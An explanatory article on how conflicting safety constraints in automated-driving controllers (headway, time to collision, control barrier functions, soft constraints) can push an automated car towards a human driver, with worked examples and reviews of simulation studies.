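# Conflicting safety constraints in automated driving, and how they can push a car towards a human driver

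## What does it mean for two safety constraints to conflict?

In automated driving, software controls a car's steering, throttle and brakes. The controller, the part of the software that picks the car's next movement, normally works under several safety constraints at once. These are conditions it should always meet, such as a minimum gap to the car ahead. Some designs add constraints on behalf of other people, such as a minimum gap for the driver behind. Two constraints conflict when the controller cannot meet both. Many nearby cars have human drivers, whom the automated car can influence but not command, so a conflict can leave it too close to one of them.

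An automated car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in a single lane. The car ahead, the leader, is 26 m away and has just braked to 12 m/s. The car behind, the follower, is 20 m back and travelling at 23 m/s, and its driver is looking at a phone. The harder the automated car brakes, the more room it keeps in front and the less it leaves behind. Whether any level of braking would keep both gaps safe depends on what counts as a safe gap, and engineers have more than one way of measuring that.

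### Time headway and time to collision

Time headway is the gap to the car ahead divided by one's own speed. The automated car has a gap of 26 m and a speed of 20 m/s, so its headway is 1.3 seconds. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, cite the "half the speedometer" rule of thumb, which sets the minimum gap in metres at half the speed in km/h. At this speed the rule requires 36 m, or 1.8 seconds, so the car is 10 m too close. Yu, Zhao and Molnar (2023), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles*, simulated an automated car with human-driven cars behind it and set the minimum at 1 second. That is 20 m at this speed, so the car has 6 m to spare.

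Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. The automated car is 26 m behind the leader and closing at 8 m/s, so it has 3.25 seconds. The follower is closing on the automated car at 3 m/s and has 6.7 seconds. Time to collision depends only on the gap and the difference in speed, so a car 3 m behind a lorry on a motorway, travelling at the same speed, has an infinite time to collision despite a dangerously short headway. Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023), in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control*, compared minimum distance, headway and time to collision for an automated car following a human-driven one. They found headway the strictest of the three because it requires the largest gap at a given speed.

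### Barrier functions and safety filters

A barrier function turns a safety constraint into a single number, h(x), which the controller computes from the traffic state x (the gaps and speeds). The number is zero or more when the constraint holds. For a minimum headway of 1 second, h is the gap minus the distance the car covers in one second, here 26 − 20 = 6 m. One could keep h above zero by forbidding it ever to fall, but then the car could never use up any of its spare room, even with an empty kilometre ahead. The usual condition is milder:

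$$\dot h(x) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition means that h may fall no faster than γ times its current value. If γ is 0.5 per second, a margin of 6 m may shrink at no more than 3 m/s, a margin of 2 m at no more than 1 m/s, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. Ames and colleagues proved that a system stays safe if it starts in a safe state and always meets a condition of this type.

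The car's acceleration affects how fast h falls, so the barrier condition limits the acceleration. A safety filter applies that limit. Another part of the software proposes an acceleration u₀, chosen with comfort or traffic flow in mind, and the filter looks for the acceleration u that minimises (u − u₀)² while meeting the barrier condition. This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in u and the constraints are linear in u. A computer can solve a small one many times a second.

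The program is almost trivial when it has only one constraint and one number to choose. Molnar and colleagues show that, for the headway constraint, it reduces to taking the smaller of two accelerations, the proposed one and the largest safe one. In the example, the gap in front is shrinking at 8 m/s, and the condition allows the margin to shrink at 3 m/s at most. Each 1 m/s² of braking slows the loss of margin by 1 m/s, because a slower car needs less room, so the car must brake at 5 m/s² or harder. If the planner proposes braking at 2 m/s², the filter raises it to 5, but it would leave a proposed 6 unchanged.

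### Why two guarantees do not add up

A second constraint, with the same γ, requires a minimum time to collision of 2 seconds for the driver behind. If that driver keeps a steady speed, the automated car can brake at no more than 2 m/s², by a similar calculation. The constraint for the leader requires braking of at least 5 m/s², so no acceleration meets both constraints, though each is easy to meet alone. The set of constraints is therefore infeasible, and the quadratic program has no solution.

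At that moment neither constraint is broken, because the car still has a margin of 6 m in front and 14 m behind. The conflict is between the limits on how fast each margin may shrink, which depend on γ. Yu and colleagues set γ to 10 per second in their simulations. With that value, the same traffic state would not yet produce a conflict, but one could still arise later, with thinner margins and less time. Whether a filter reports infeasibility therefore depends on both the situation on the road and how early the designer has the filter step in.

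A proof about one barrier function establishes that in every state some acceleration satisfies its condition. A second proof can establish the same for another function, but neither proof shows that one acceleration satisfies both conditions. Yu and colleagues state that the guarantee that a suitable acceleration exists no longer holds once several constraints apply together. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call constraints compatible in a given state if one input meets them all, and note that most results in the field cover a single constraint. They prove compatibility for a broad class of systems, but the proof requires as many independent controls as there are quantities to keep within bounds, and it ignores limits on the controls. It therefore does not cover a car in a single lane, which has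 two gaps to maintain, only its acceleration to maintain them with, and limited braking. Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, studied the case with limited controls and describe compatibility as difficult to check in general.

Engineers usually resolve infeasibility by making some constraints soft, which means the controller may break them but incurs a penalty for doing so. The amount by which it breaks a constraint is called the slack. Yu and colleagues keep the constraint on the automated car's own gap hard, so the controller may never break it, and make the constraints on the gaps of the drivers behind soft. Each soft constraint gets a slack variable σ, and the program minimises the change to the proposed acceleration plus a large multiple of σ². In the running example, such a filter would brake at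 5 m/s². The margin behind would then shrink at 13 m/s. The barrier condition allows only 7 m/s, so a slack of 6 m/s is needed to give the program a solution, and the person with the phone is left with less room.

### Learned controllers, penalties and constraints

Many controllers learn their behaviour through training instead of following hand-written formulas. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each step. People write the rule for calculating the reward, and training produces a driving style by adjusting the controller to increase the total. In imitation learning, training adjusts the controller until its actions resemble those of recorded human drivers in the same situations. Such a controller tends to pick up the drivers' good and bad habits, and it has few examples to learn from for situations that are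 rare in the recordings, as near-collisions tend to be.

A designer can put safety into a reward as a penalty, say minus 50 points for every second below the minimum headway. A controller that earns 60 points by tailgating for a second still gains 10 overall. A constraint rules out the action however many points it would earn. This difference matters when two safety requirements conflict. A filter with two hard constraints fails visibly, because the solver finds no solution. If the requirements are penalties instead, some action still has the best total, so the controller breaks one requirement or the other and no error appears.

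The size of the penalties then matters a lot. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) review ways to plan a car's path under many requirements and object that numerical weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misread. They also note that controllers trained by supervised or reinforcement learning run fast but typically lack formal guarantees. The objection to weights partly applies to soft constraints too, since the multiple on the slack is also a weight.

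### Conflicts now, conflicts later and conflicts between rules

With the driver on the phone, no action satisfies both constraints now. This kind of conflict depends on the particular traffic state. If the driver looks up and brakes, the automated car is allowed to brake harder, and the conflict may disappear half a second later.

In other cases, the car has an acceptable action now, but every possible sequence of actions eventually violates a constraint. Suppose a car comes over a crest on a two-lane road at 30 m/s and finds a stationary queue 50 m ahead and a stream of oncoming traffic in the other lane. It will stay clear of both for another second, but braking at 7 m/s² it needs 64 m to stop, so it must eventually hit the queue or swerve into the traffic. At 15 m/s it would have needed only 16 m. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, gave that name to states from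 which a collision eventually occurs whatever the system does next. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the more extreme example of a robotic vehicle 2 m from a wall at 100 km/h, and shows for a simple moving mass that the region of such states grows with the square of the speed.

LaValle adds that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in that region. Planners therefore tend to use a cautious test instead. For example, the planner in *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) accepts a plan only if it ends in a state from which the car can still brake to a stop without a collision.

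A plain safety filter examines only the present moment, so it can lead a vehicle into an avoidable conflict. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a drone that had to stay within radio range of two fixed stations. At the start, a single acceleration could satisfy both range constraints with 12 m/s² to spare. The filter approved a command that was allowed at that moment. In the state predicted half a second later, each constraint could still be satisfied alone, but satisfying both was impossible by a shortfall of about 0.2 m/s². Another command available at the start would have kept both constraints jointly satisfiable, but the filter had no way to distinguish it from the one it approved. The numbers from this drone simulation do not carry over to cars, but the mechanism of several constraints drawing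 on one limited acceleration does.

Written rules can also contradict each other. For example, a broken-down car might block a lane whose boundary line the automated car may not cross. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2015) explain that if the programmer treats traffic law as a set of strict constraints, the automated car stops behind the broken-down car and cannot continue, and the two together become a larger obstacle for the traffic behind. If the lane boundary is a soft constraint, the car can go round, but they point out that it may be unable to see oncoming traffic in time.

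A car that waits forever behind the broken-down vehicle breaks neither the rule against collisions nor the rule against crossing the line. The rules conflict only if there is a further requirement, such as a duty to make progress or to keep the road clear. A closer reading of the law also resolves some apparent contradictions. An interviewee in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* argues that a car which crosses a double yellow line to avoid hitting a cyclist, with nothing coming the other way, may have violated the traffic code without having broken the law. But that argument depends on avoiding a collision, so it doesn't cover a car that has already stopped safely behind a breakdown. Better brakes or earlier planning will not get that car moving. Someone has to decide which rule yields, either by ranking the rules beforehand or by rewriting them.

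All of these differ from an ordinary trade-off between safety and speed or comfort. In the cruise control that Ames and colleagues simulated, the minimum headway is a hard constraint and the desired speed a soft one. Their car, set to cruise at 22 m/s, reached that speed when the road allowed it and otherwise settled at the speed of the slower car ahead, so the conflict only made it arrive later. In the program, slack on the desired speed looks just like slack on a follower's gap, so the algebra alone does not show whether relaxing a constraint delays the trip or endangers a person.

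A comfort limit can also conflict with a safety constraint if the designer makes it a hard constraint. The simulated car exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration because the first version of the program didn't restrict the force at the wheels. A designer might respond by capping braking at, for example, 3 m/s². But when the leader brakes and the headway condition requires 5 m/s², that cap would leave the filter without a solution, even with no car behind.

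## How can keeping two safe gaps at once push a car towards a human driver?

In the earlier example, a minimum time to collision protected the distracted driver, and a minimum headway protected the automated car. Yu and colleagues can give both the same kind of constraint, which makes the algebra short enough to follow by hand. Their automated car drives in a single lane between two human-driven cars. It cannot affect the leader's speed, and it can affect the follower's driver only by changing its own speed.

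Call the gap ahead of the automated car s₀ and its speed v₀. The follower's gap and speed are s₁ and v₁, and the leader's speed is v_L. With a minimum headway of τ seconds for both cars, the two safety margins are

$$h_0 = s_0 - \tau v_0, \qquad h_1 = s_1 - \tau v_1$$

### The gap ahead sets a cap

The gap ahead changes at the rate v_L − v₀. The distance the automated car needs, τv₀, changes at the rate τu, where u is its acceleration. The barrier condition says that h₀ may fall no faster than γh₀, and solving it for u gives

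$$u \le \frac{v_L - v_0 + \gamma h_0}{\tau}$$

This caps the car's acceleration. The cap falls when the vehicle ahead is slower or the margin is small, and the car has to brake when the cap is below zero.

### The follower's gap sets a floor

The same steps fail for the follower. Its margin changes at the rate

$$\dot h_1 = v_0 - v_1 - \tau a_1$$

where a₁ is the follower's own acceleration, and u does not appear. Pressing the accelerator changes the automated car's speed first and the gap behind it only afterwards, so at any given instant the automated car has no say in how fast h₁ is falling. A barrier condition on h₁ alone therefore puts no limit on u.

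One could differentiate again until u appears. Yu and colleagues avoid this because each further car in the chain adds another derivative, and Zhao and Yu (2023), in *Robust Safety for Mixed-Autonomy Traffic with Delays and Disturbances*, add that the resulting constraints are more sensitive to the choice of parameters. Pulling away also creates very little extra headway for the drivers in Yu and colleagues' simulations, who add 0.9 m/s² of acceleration for every 1 m/s by which the car in front is faster. If the automated car pulls away by 1 m/s, such a driver's gap grows by 1 m each second, but at τ = 1 s the distance that driver needs soon grows by 0.9 m each second as well.

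Yu and colleagues use the difference between the two margins instead, h₁ − h₀, and require it to be zero or more. If h₀ is also zero or more, then h₁ must be too, so the follower has a safe headway. The difference does contain u, through h₀, and its barrier condition works out as

$$u \ge \frac{v_L - v_0 - \dot h_1 - \gamma (h_1 - h_0)}{\tau}$$

The modified constraint requires the follower's margin to be at least as large as the automated car's own. When the follower's margin shrinks, the automated car can comply immediately only by reducing its own margin, which means driving closer to the leader.

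### When the floor rises above the cap

Now add the two barrier conditions. The first limits how fast h₀ may fall, the second limits how fast h₁ − h₀ may fall, and with the same γ in both, h₀ cancels and takes u with it:

$$\dot h_1 \ge -\gamma h_1$$

If this fails, no acceleration can satisfy both conditions, and if it holds, some acceleration can, because the cap minus the floor equals (ḣ₁ + γh₁)/τ. So the two constraints conflict exactly when the follower's headway margin is falling faster than γh₁. The automated car cannot change that rate at this instant, so no choice of u removes the conflict. Only the follower's driver can do so immediately, by braking or at least easing off.

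Cohen and colleagues state the general rule behind this trick. For any set of constraints that are linear in the input, some input satisfies them all if and only if every weighted sum of the constraints that cancels the input, with non-negative weights, is zero or more. With one cap and one floor, there is essentially one sum to check.

The compatibility proof covers fixed limits, such as keeping a car's speed between 15 and 25 m/s. The barrier conditions then set a cap and a floor on the car's acceleration, and the cap is always above the floor by γ times 10 m/s, so the car can satisfy both. Keeping two safe gaps has no such guarantee, because the limits are moving cars and one of them may be closing in.

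Changing the constants only partly helps. Zhao and Yu write the modified barrier more generally as h₁ − ηh₀, where η is a positive constant the designer picks. Multiplying the first condition by η before adding gives the same test, so η changes the height of the floor but not when the conflict begins. A larger γ for the gap ahead does help, because the car may then use up its front margin faster, but this benefits the driver behind at the expense of the driver ahead.

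### A worked example

Let τ be 1 second and γ be 1 per second. The leader drives at 18 m/s, the automated car at 20 m/s, and the follower at 23 m/s while accelerating at 0.5 m/s². The automated car has gaps of 22 m ahead and 25 m behind. Nobody is about to crash, and both headways are a little over 1 second.

Both margins are 2 m (22 − 20 and 25 − 23). The gap ahead caps the automated car's acceleration at 18 − 20 + 2 = 0, so the car may hold its speed but not increase it. The follower's margin is falling by 3 m/s because the follower is faster, and by another 0.5 m/s because it needs more room as it speeds up, for a total of 3.5 m/s. The difference h₁ − h₀ is zero and may not fall, so the automated car's acceleration must be at least 18 − 20 + 3.5 = 1.5 m/s². One constraint therefore allows no acceleration while the other requires at least 1.5 m/s², and the difference between these limits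 is the amount the test predicts, 3.5 − 2.

The floor depends on a₁, the human driver's acceleration, which is partly a guess. If the filter assumes that the driver has noticed the slower car and is braking at 1 m/s², the floor falls to zero and the calculation shows no conflict, even though there is still one on the road. By contrast, the car-following formula in Yu and colleagues' simulations has drivers aim for 30 m/s when they have a 25 m gap, so it would put this driver's acceleration at 1.5 m/s² and the floor at 2.5 m/s². *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Yan and Yang, 2024) uses the same two-gap construction and estimates each driver's behaviour from observation, which should reduce the error. But no estimate from past driving will reliably predict when a driver will look down at a phone.

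### How the weights split the shortfall

Suppose that the designer makes both constraints soft, with weights p₀ for the gap ahead and p₁ for the follower, and that the planner proposes zero acceleration. Any acceleration u between 0 and 1.5 breaks the cap by u and misses the floor by 1.5 − u. The filter then minimises

$$u^2 + p_0 u^2 + p_1 (1.5 - u)^2$$

and the answer is

$$u = \frac{1.5\, p_1}{1 + p_0 + p_1}$$

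With both weights at 100, this is about 0.75 m/s². The car speeds up towards a slower leader, and the follower still gets only half of what its constraint requires. Lowering p₀ to 10 raises the result to 1.35, while lowering p₁ to 10 instead reduces it to 0.14. Once both weights are large, only their ratio, set in a configuration file, determines how the shortfall is divided between two people on the road. The even split also depends on squaring the slack. With equal unsquared penalties, the filter would give the follower nothing, because the planner's proposal of zero would decide the result.

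A soft constraint can be violated even without a conflict. Suppose the cap is too high to matter and the planner proposes an acceleration below the floor. The filter makes only a fraction p₁τ²/(1 + p₁τ²) of the correction needed to reach the floor. Yu and colleagues use a weight of 100 and a τ of 1 second, which gives 99% of the correction. Zhou and colleagues set their weights to 1 "for simplicity" and the minimum headway to 0.3 seconds, which gives about 8% for a single follower. Their planner is a learned controller that trains together with the filter, so it could learn to propose accelerations closer to the floor, but the follower's protection would then come largely from the training and only slightly from the constraint.

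### Two seconds later

One instant of acceleration hurts nobody, so it is worth running the filter for longer. Let the leader hold 18 m/s and let the follower's driver keep gaining speed without reacting, to reach 24 m/s after two seconds. The planner proposes zero acceleration throughout. Solving the equations of motion gives these outcomes:

| Setting | Gap ahead | Gap behind | Time to collision ahead | Time to collision behind |
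|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, steady 20 m/s | 18.0 m | 18.0 m | 9.0 s | 4.5 s |
| Gap ahead hard, follower soft | 19.1 m | 16.9 m | 23.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Both soft, weights of 100 | 17.6 m | 18.4 m | 7.8 s | 4.9 s |
| Follower's modified constraint hard, gap ahead soft | 16.6 m | 19.4 m | 5.3 s | 6.7 s |

The two gaps add up to 36 m in every row because the leader and the follower end up in the same places whatever the automated car does. The filter only determines where the car sits between them. A 1-second headway for the follower would take up 24 m, leaving 12 m in front of the automated car. That is enough for a 1-second headway only at 12 m/s or less, and the car could not have moved that far forward in two seconds and ended at such a low speed. No setting of the filter could have kept both headways from this starting point.

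When the gap ahead is a hard constraint, the automated car barely brakes. Its deceleration peaks at about 0.7 m/s², roughly the same as lifting off the accelerator. But the follower is now closing at more than 5 m/s, with a time to collision of 3.3 seconds. Zhou and colleagues penalise times below 4 seconds as dangerous when training their controller, and this is the only row below that threshold. The follower's driver could still match speeds by braking very gently, at 0.8 m/s², so the danger comes entirely from the driver not looking up.

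In this example, the soft constraint for the follower also makes no difference to the car's motion, because the cap limits the acceleration to the same value with or without it. A filter that ignored the driver behind would have produced the same 16.9 m. Existing cruise control and automatic emergency braking typically work this way, considering only the vehicle directly ahead, according to *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025).

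In the last row of the table, the follower's modified constraint holds for the full two seconds, yet the follower's headway ends at 0.81 seconds and the automated car's at 0.78, both below the minimum of 1 second. The filter kept h₁ − h₀ at zero while h₁ and h₀ fell together to about −4.6 m. The modified barrier protects the follower only while h₀ is not negative, and h₀ went negative after about 0.6 seconds. From then on, the filter was accelerating the car towards the leader to keep the two margins equal, even though this no longer guaranteed either car a safe headway. Yu and colleagues are aware that the follower's protection depends on h₀, and this is one of their reasons for treating the gap ahead as a hard constraint.

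The last row has the most balanced times to collision in the table, and its shorter time, 5.3 seconds, is longer than the shorter time in any other row. Someone who judged the outcomes by time to collision could reasonably prefer it, while someone who judged by headway would prefer the row where the gap ahead is a hard constraint, since only there does either car still have 1 second of headway. Which outcome looks best therefore depends largely on the measure the designer picked for the constraints.

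### A filter that steps in later

A γ of 10 per second, the value Yu and colleagues use, again only postpones the conflict. The cap at the start rises to 18 m/s², but the floor stays at 1.5 m/s² because h₁ − h₀ is zero, so γ has no effect on it. The filter treats the gap ahead as a hard constraint but has no conflict to resolve yet, so it speeds the automated car up towards a slower leader at almost 1.5 m/s².

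The conflict begins about half a second later, when both margins are down to about 0.3 m. The cap then drops sharply, and within another 0.3 seconds the car is braking at nearly 2 m/s². After two seconds the follower has a gap of 17.4 m and a time to collision of 3.2 seconds, almost the same as with the smaller γ. But the car in front has pulled away and then braked, which is arguably worse for the driver behind than easing off from the start.

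### A person at both ends

Both constraints protect people in this example, although braking feels cautious and accelerating towards a slower car feels reckless. Braking moves the automated car towards the driver behind, who may not be looking, and accelerating moves it towards the driver in front, who has no way of knowing that it is coming. Any passengers in the automated car could be hurt in either collision. Even holding a steady speed shortened both gaps, by 4 m in front and 7 m behind.

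Human drivers in this position also give up some of the gap ahead. In *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used drone recordings of traffic near Cologne to compare drivers with a car within 1 second behind them to drivers with a gap of at least 3 seconds behind. They matched 81 pairs in which the car ahead changed speed in a similar way. The tailgated drivers kept an average headway of 2.48 seconds to the car ahead, compared with 3.67 seconds for the others. The tailgated drivers also needed slightly less braking on average to avoid the car ahead, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of more cautious driving.

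I would not rely on the size of that difference. The second group includes a driver with an average headway of almost 28 seconds, which raises its mean, and dense traffic could shorten the gaps in front of and behind a car at the same time without any pressure from the tailgater. The direction is still plausible, and it matches the floor in the equations. But 2.48 seconds is well above any minimum discussed here, so these drivers were mostly giving up room they could spare, unlike the filter in the last row of the table, which gave up room it needed.

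### The same conflict sideways

A car changing lanes needs a safe gap both in front and behind. Suppose a car 4.5 m long has to merge into a 40 m gap between two human-driven cars, with all three travelling at 25 m/s. Keeping a headway of 1 second on each side would take 54.5 m, so no position in the gap satisfies both constraints. In the middle, the car would have about 0.7 seconds on each side. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) applies a stricter rule to the cars ahead and behind, requiring enough distance for the following car to avoid a collision if the one in front brakes as hard as it can. Whether the rear gap is safe therefore depends on the brakes and reactions of the human driver behind.

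The automated car can decline to merge, at least until its lane runs out. Alternatively, the car behind can make room. Xu, Xiao and Cassandras (2022), in *Feasibility Guaranteed Traffic Merging Control Using Control Barrier Functions*, can count on that because every car in their merging problem is automated. The cars pass the merging point in order of arrival, and each must keep about 1.8 seconds of headway to the one before it. Even then, a car's headway constraint can require harder braking than its brakes can deliver. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a limit on the state conflicts with a limit on the input.

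When people drive some of the cars, the controller has to predict what they will do. *Coordination for Connected Automated Vehicles at Merging Roadways in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2023) uses a car-following model to predict the human drivers' paths, and a safety filter that takes over when the planned movement turns out to be unsafe. The filter limits how much the automated car can accelerate, taking into account the gap to the vehicle in front, but it doesn't limit how hard the car can brake. If the prediction is wrong and the automated car brakes in the merging area, a driver close behind has to react to keep a safe gap.

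An automated car passing a cyclist while another car is coming the other way needs a safe gap on both sides. On a road with lanes 3.25 m wide, the cyclist's outer elbow might be 1.1 m from the kerb. If the automated car is 1.9 m wide and leaves the cyclist 1.5 m, its far side is 4.5 m from the kerb, well over the centre line. The near side of an oncoming car of the same width, in the middle of its own lane, is about 3.9 m from that kerb, so the two would collide. To miss the oncoming car by half a metre, the automated car would have to pass about 0.4 m from the cyclist.

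Steering cannot solve this, but braking usually can, since the car can wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear. If somebody is following closely, though, slowing to the cyclist's speed shrinks the gap behind. The car must again slow enough to keep a safe gap ahead without slowing so much that the gap behind becomes unsafe.

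## What did simulations with human-driven cars behind the automated one find?

The "drivers" behind the automated car in these simulations are car-following formulas, and no person sat at a wheel. Yu and colleagues calculate each driver's acceleration as

$$a = 0.6\,\bigl(V(s) - v\bigr) + 0.9\,(v_{\text{front}} - v)$$

where s is the gap ahead, v is the driver's own speed, v_front is the speed of the car in front, and V(s) is the speed the driver aims for at that gap. V(s) is zero up to a gap of 5 m, 20 m/s at 20 m, and 40 m/s from 35 m upwards. A driver of this kind reacts instantly and never looks at a phone, so the researchers add human error by overriding the formula for a few seconds.

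### A braking leader and a surging follower

Yu and colleagues put four cars in a single lane: a leader, the automated car and two human-driven followers. All start at 20 m/s with gaps of 20 m. In the first scenario, the leader brakes at 6 m/s² for 3.3 seconds, which brings it almost to a standstill, and then accelerates back to its old speed. In the second, the leader holds its speed while the last follower accelerates at 6 m/s² for 2.5 seconds. That takes the follower from 72 to 126 km/h, and few road cars could accelerate that quickly. If the car in front of it kept a steady speed, the follower would close almost 19 m of the 20 m gap and still be approaching at 15 m/s when the formula began controlling it again.

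The automated car's planner is a traffic-smoothing controller, designed to reduce changes in the leader's speed before they reach the last follower. It responds to the gaps behind the car as well as the gap ahead. With the settings in these simulations, each metre missing from a follower's gap adds 2 m/s² to the automated car's acceleration, while each metre missing from the gap ahead subtracts only about 1.3 m/s².

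Without a safety filter, this planner causes a collision in both scenarios. When the leader brakes, the automated car brakes too gently, because harder braking would pass more of the disturbance on to the cars behind, and it hits the leader. When the last follower surges, the automated car accelerates to make room and hits a leader that is driving normally. The second collision is the clearest case of a controller endangering one driver to protect another, although here the planner causes it and no safety constraint is involved.

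With the filter, the automated car avoids hitting the leader in both scenarios. In the braking scenario, the followers also avoid a collision, and the last one still slows down less than the leader. The automated car's safety margin falls slightly below zero, even though the filter treats it as a hard constraint. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the filter's simplified, linear model of the drivers, who behave nonlinearly in the simulations.

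In those runs, the cars could brake and accelerate as hard as the equations required. When Yu and colleagues limited every car's braking and acceleration to 7 m/s², the filtered automated car hit the braking leader after all. The collision was physically avoidable, because a car braking at 7 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 29 m, and this one had its 20 m gap plus the 33 m that the leader covered while slowing down. It could have waited more than a second before braking fully and still stopped in time. But the filter did not account for the limit, and by the time it required hard braking, the car could not brake hard enough.

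### A longer gap ahead costs the last driver

Yu and colleagues then varied the settings to see how violent a manoeuvre the four cars could complete safely with limited acceleration. They counted a run as safe if no cars touched, even if they missed each other by only a few centimetres.

Most of these runs used a stopping-distance rule, which requires the gap to be at least τ times the closing speed, plus the distance needed to reduce that closing speed to zero at a deceleration of 7 m/s². The constant τ is not a time headway, but a larger τ still requires a larger gap when the car is closing in.

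When the leader brakes, a larger τ only helps. The automated car can avoid a collision under harder braking, and with a large enough τ it avoids one however hard the leader brakes. Neither follower collides at any setting, even if the leader stops completely. The lack of follower collisions depends heavily on the formula, which makes both followers brake the instant the car in front slows down. A person who took a second to react to a car braking at 6 m/s² would lose 3 m of gap in that time and be closing at 6 m/s.

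When the last follower surges, the automated car is safe in almost all the cases tested, except at the smallest τ. But the last follower survives a smaller range of surges at the largest τ. The follower in between avoids a collision at every setting.

This happens because the rule limits how fast the automated car may approach the leader. At the starting gap of 20 m, the limit is 11 m/s with a τ of 1 second and just under 6 m/s with a τ of 3 seconds. The last follower in the original surge ends up 15 m/s faster than the leader. The less the automated car may speed up, the smaller the gap it can open behind it, and the sooner the last follower runs out of room. The collisions show the effect of the conflict between the cap and the floor described in the previous section.

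Yu and colleagues used the same τ for every car, so raising it also raised the gap that the filter was meant to keep for the followers. The last follower still ended up less safe, because its constraint is soft and the automated car's is hard. A stricter safety standard for every car can therefore leave one person less safe if only some of the constraints have to hold.

Yu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 10, 100 and 1,000 on the soft constraints and found only slight variation in the surges and braking that the cars survived. This fits the previous section's calculations, in which weights this large already produced most of the correction a follower needs, and had no effect once the hard constraint ahead limited the acceleration. The researchers also found that the stopping-distance rule did slightly better than a minimum headway or a minimum time to collision when the leader braked,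 and that the three were almost equal when the follower surged.

In one test, Yu and colleagues gave the lead car the recorded speed of a real car on the I-80 motorway in California, including one episode of harsh braking. The automated car hit the leader without the filter but not with it, and the filter also coped with much shorter starting gaps. The test is useful evidence about the gap ahead because a person really did brake like that. It provides little evidence about the gap behind, because the followers were still modelled with formulas and none of them surged. The test also used a τ of 3 seconds, the largest value in the comparison of gap rules.

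Parts of the design have been tested on real roads. Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which automated cars damped stop-and-go waves in mixed traffic, and others in which heavy trucks used a barrier-function cruise control. These trials support the parts of the design that smooth traffic and protect the gap ahead, which are the less contested parts of the problem.

### A learned controller inside the filter

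A hand-written planner's settings show how it reacts to the cars behind. Zhou and colleagues replaced that planner with a controller trained by reinforcement learning and put it inside a similar filter. The filter treats the automated car's headway as a hard constraint and the followers' headways as soft constraints, with a weight of 1 and a minimum of 0.3 seconds. They also added a constraint to keep the hard headway requirement compatible with the car's braking limits.

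The simulated line has five cars, with the automated one in the middle, and starts at 15 m/s with gaps of 20 m. The reward penalises differences in speed along the line, long headways and short times to collision. In training, the leader's speed varied randomly by small amounts. The tests used emergencies that were not part of the controller's training, which is a fair way to check whether the filter works in unfamiliar situations.

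The researchers varied how hard and for how long a car ahead braked, and recorded which combinations ended without a collision. The set of safe combinations was almost 60% larger with the filter than with a controller trained without it. When the car directly behind the automated one accelerated instead, it could do so for 0.8 seconds longer on average with the filter before the situation became unsafe.

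Those gains are relative to a fairly weak baseline. In one braking test, a car ahead slowed at 4 m/s² for 2.5 seconds. The learned controller without a filter hit the car in front, but an automated car that followed the human-driver formula did not. In that test, the filter removed a danger that the training had introduced.

The tests with a surging follower are more informative, because the ordinary formula failed there too. The follower accelerated at 1 m/s² for 4 seconds and held its higher speed for another 4. That is a much more ordinary mistake than the surge in Yu and colleagues' simulations, but it uses up 24 m, and the gap was only 20 m. The outcome depended on which follower surged and on whether the automated car had a learned estimate of how the drivers behave:

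| Controller | First follower surges | Second follower surges |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driver formula | Collision | Collision |
| Learned, no filter | Collision | Collision |
| Learned, filter without driver estimates | No collision | Collision |
| Learned, filter with driver estimates | No collision | No collision |

(Zhou and colleagues call these followers vehicles 3 and 4 in their text and 4 and 5 in the captions. The two sets of numbers appear to mean the same cars, with the count starting at zero in one and at one in the other.)

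The second column is consistent with the earlier point that the lower limit on the automated car's acceleration depends on a guess about the human driver. The guess was easier here than on a road because every simulated driver followed one formula with fixed settings. The estimator had to recover only a few constants and a smooth correction, and did not have to account for tiredness or impatience.

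It is also hard to tell how much of the protection came from the filter acting at the moment of danger and how much came from training the controller with it. Running the same trained controller with the followers' constraints switched off would separate the two effects.

The method's mathematical guarantee applies to the automated car's gap ahead. The evidence that it makes the drivers behind safer consists of a few simulated surges. Zhou and colleagues describe the method as providing a "system-level safety guarantee", meaning one for the whole line of cars. In discussing the results, they write more accurately that the followers' safety is "not guaranteed but rather enhanced", because the followers' constraints are soft.

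### Two automated cars share the shortage

If one automated car has too little room to give the driver behind it, a second one further ahead might provide more. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control*, simulated a line of eight cars, including two automated cars with a human-driven car between them. The constraint for each human driver behind includes the margins of all the automated cars ahead within communication range, so several cars can speed up to make room for one driver. The automated cars' own headways remain hard constraints. Each automated car also predicts what the others will do and adds a safety margin calculated to cover the prediction error 99% of the time.

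With the filter and cooperation, the line survived a set of braking manoeuvres nearly 100% larger than it did with learned controllers that had no filter. It also survived a nearly 70% larger set of surges by the driver behind the second automated car. Both increases combine the effects of the filter and cooperation, so the 70% cannot be attributed to cooperation alone.

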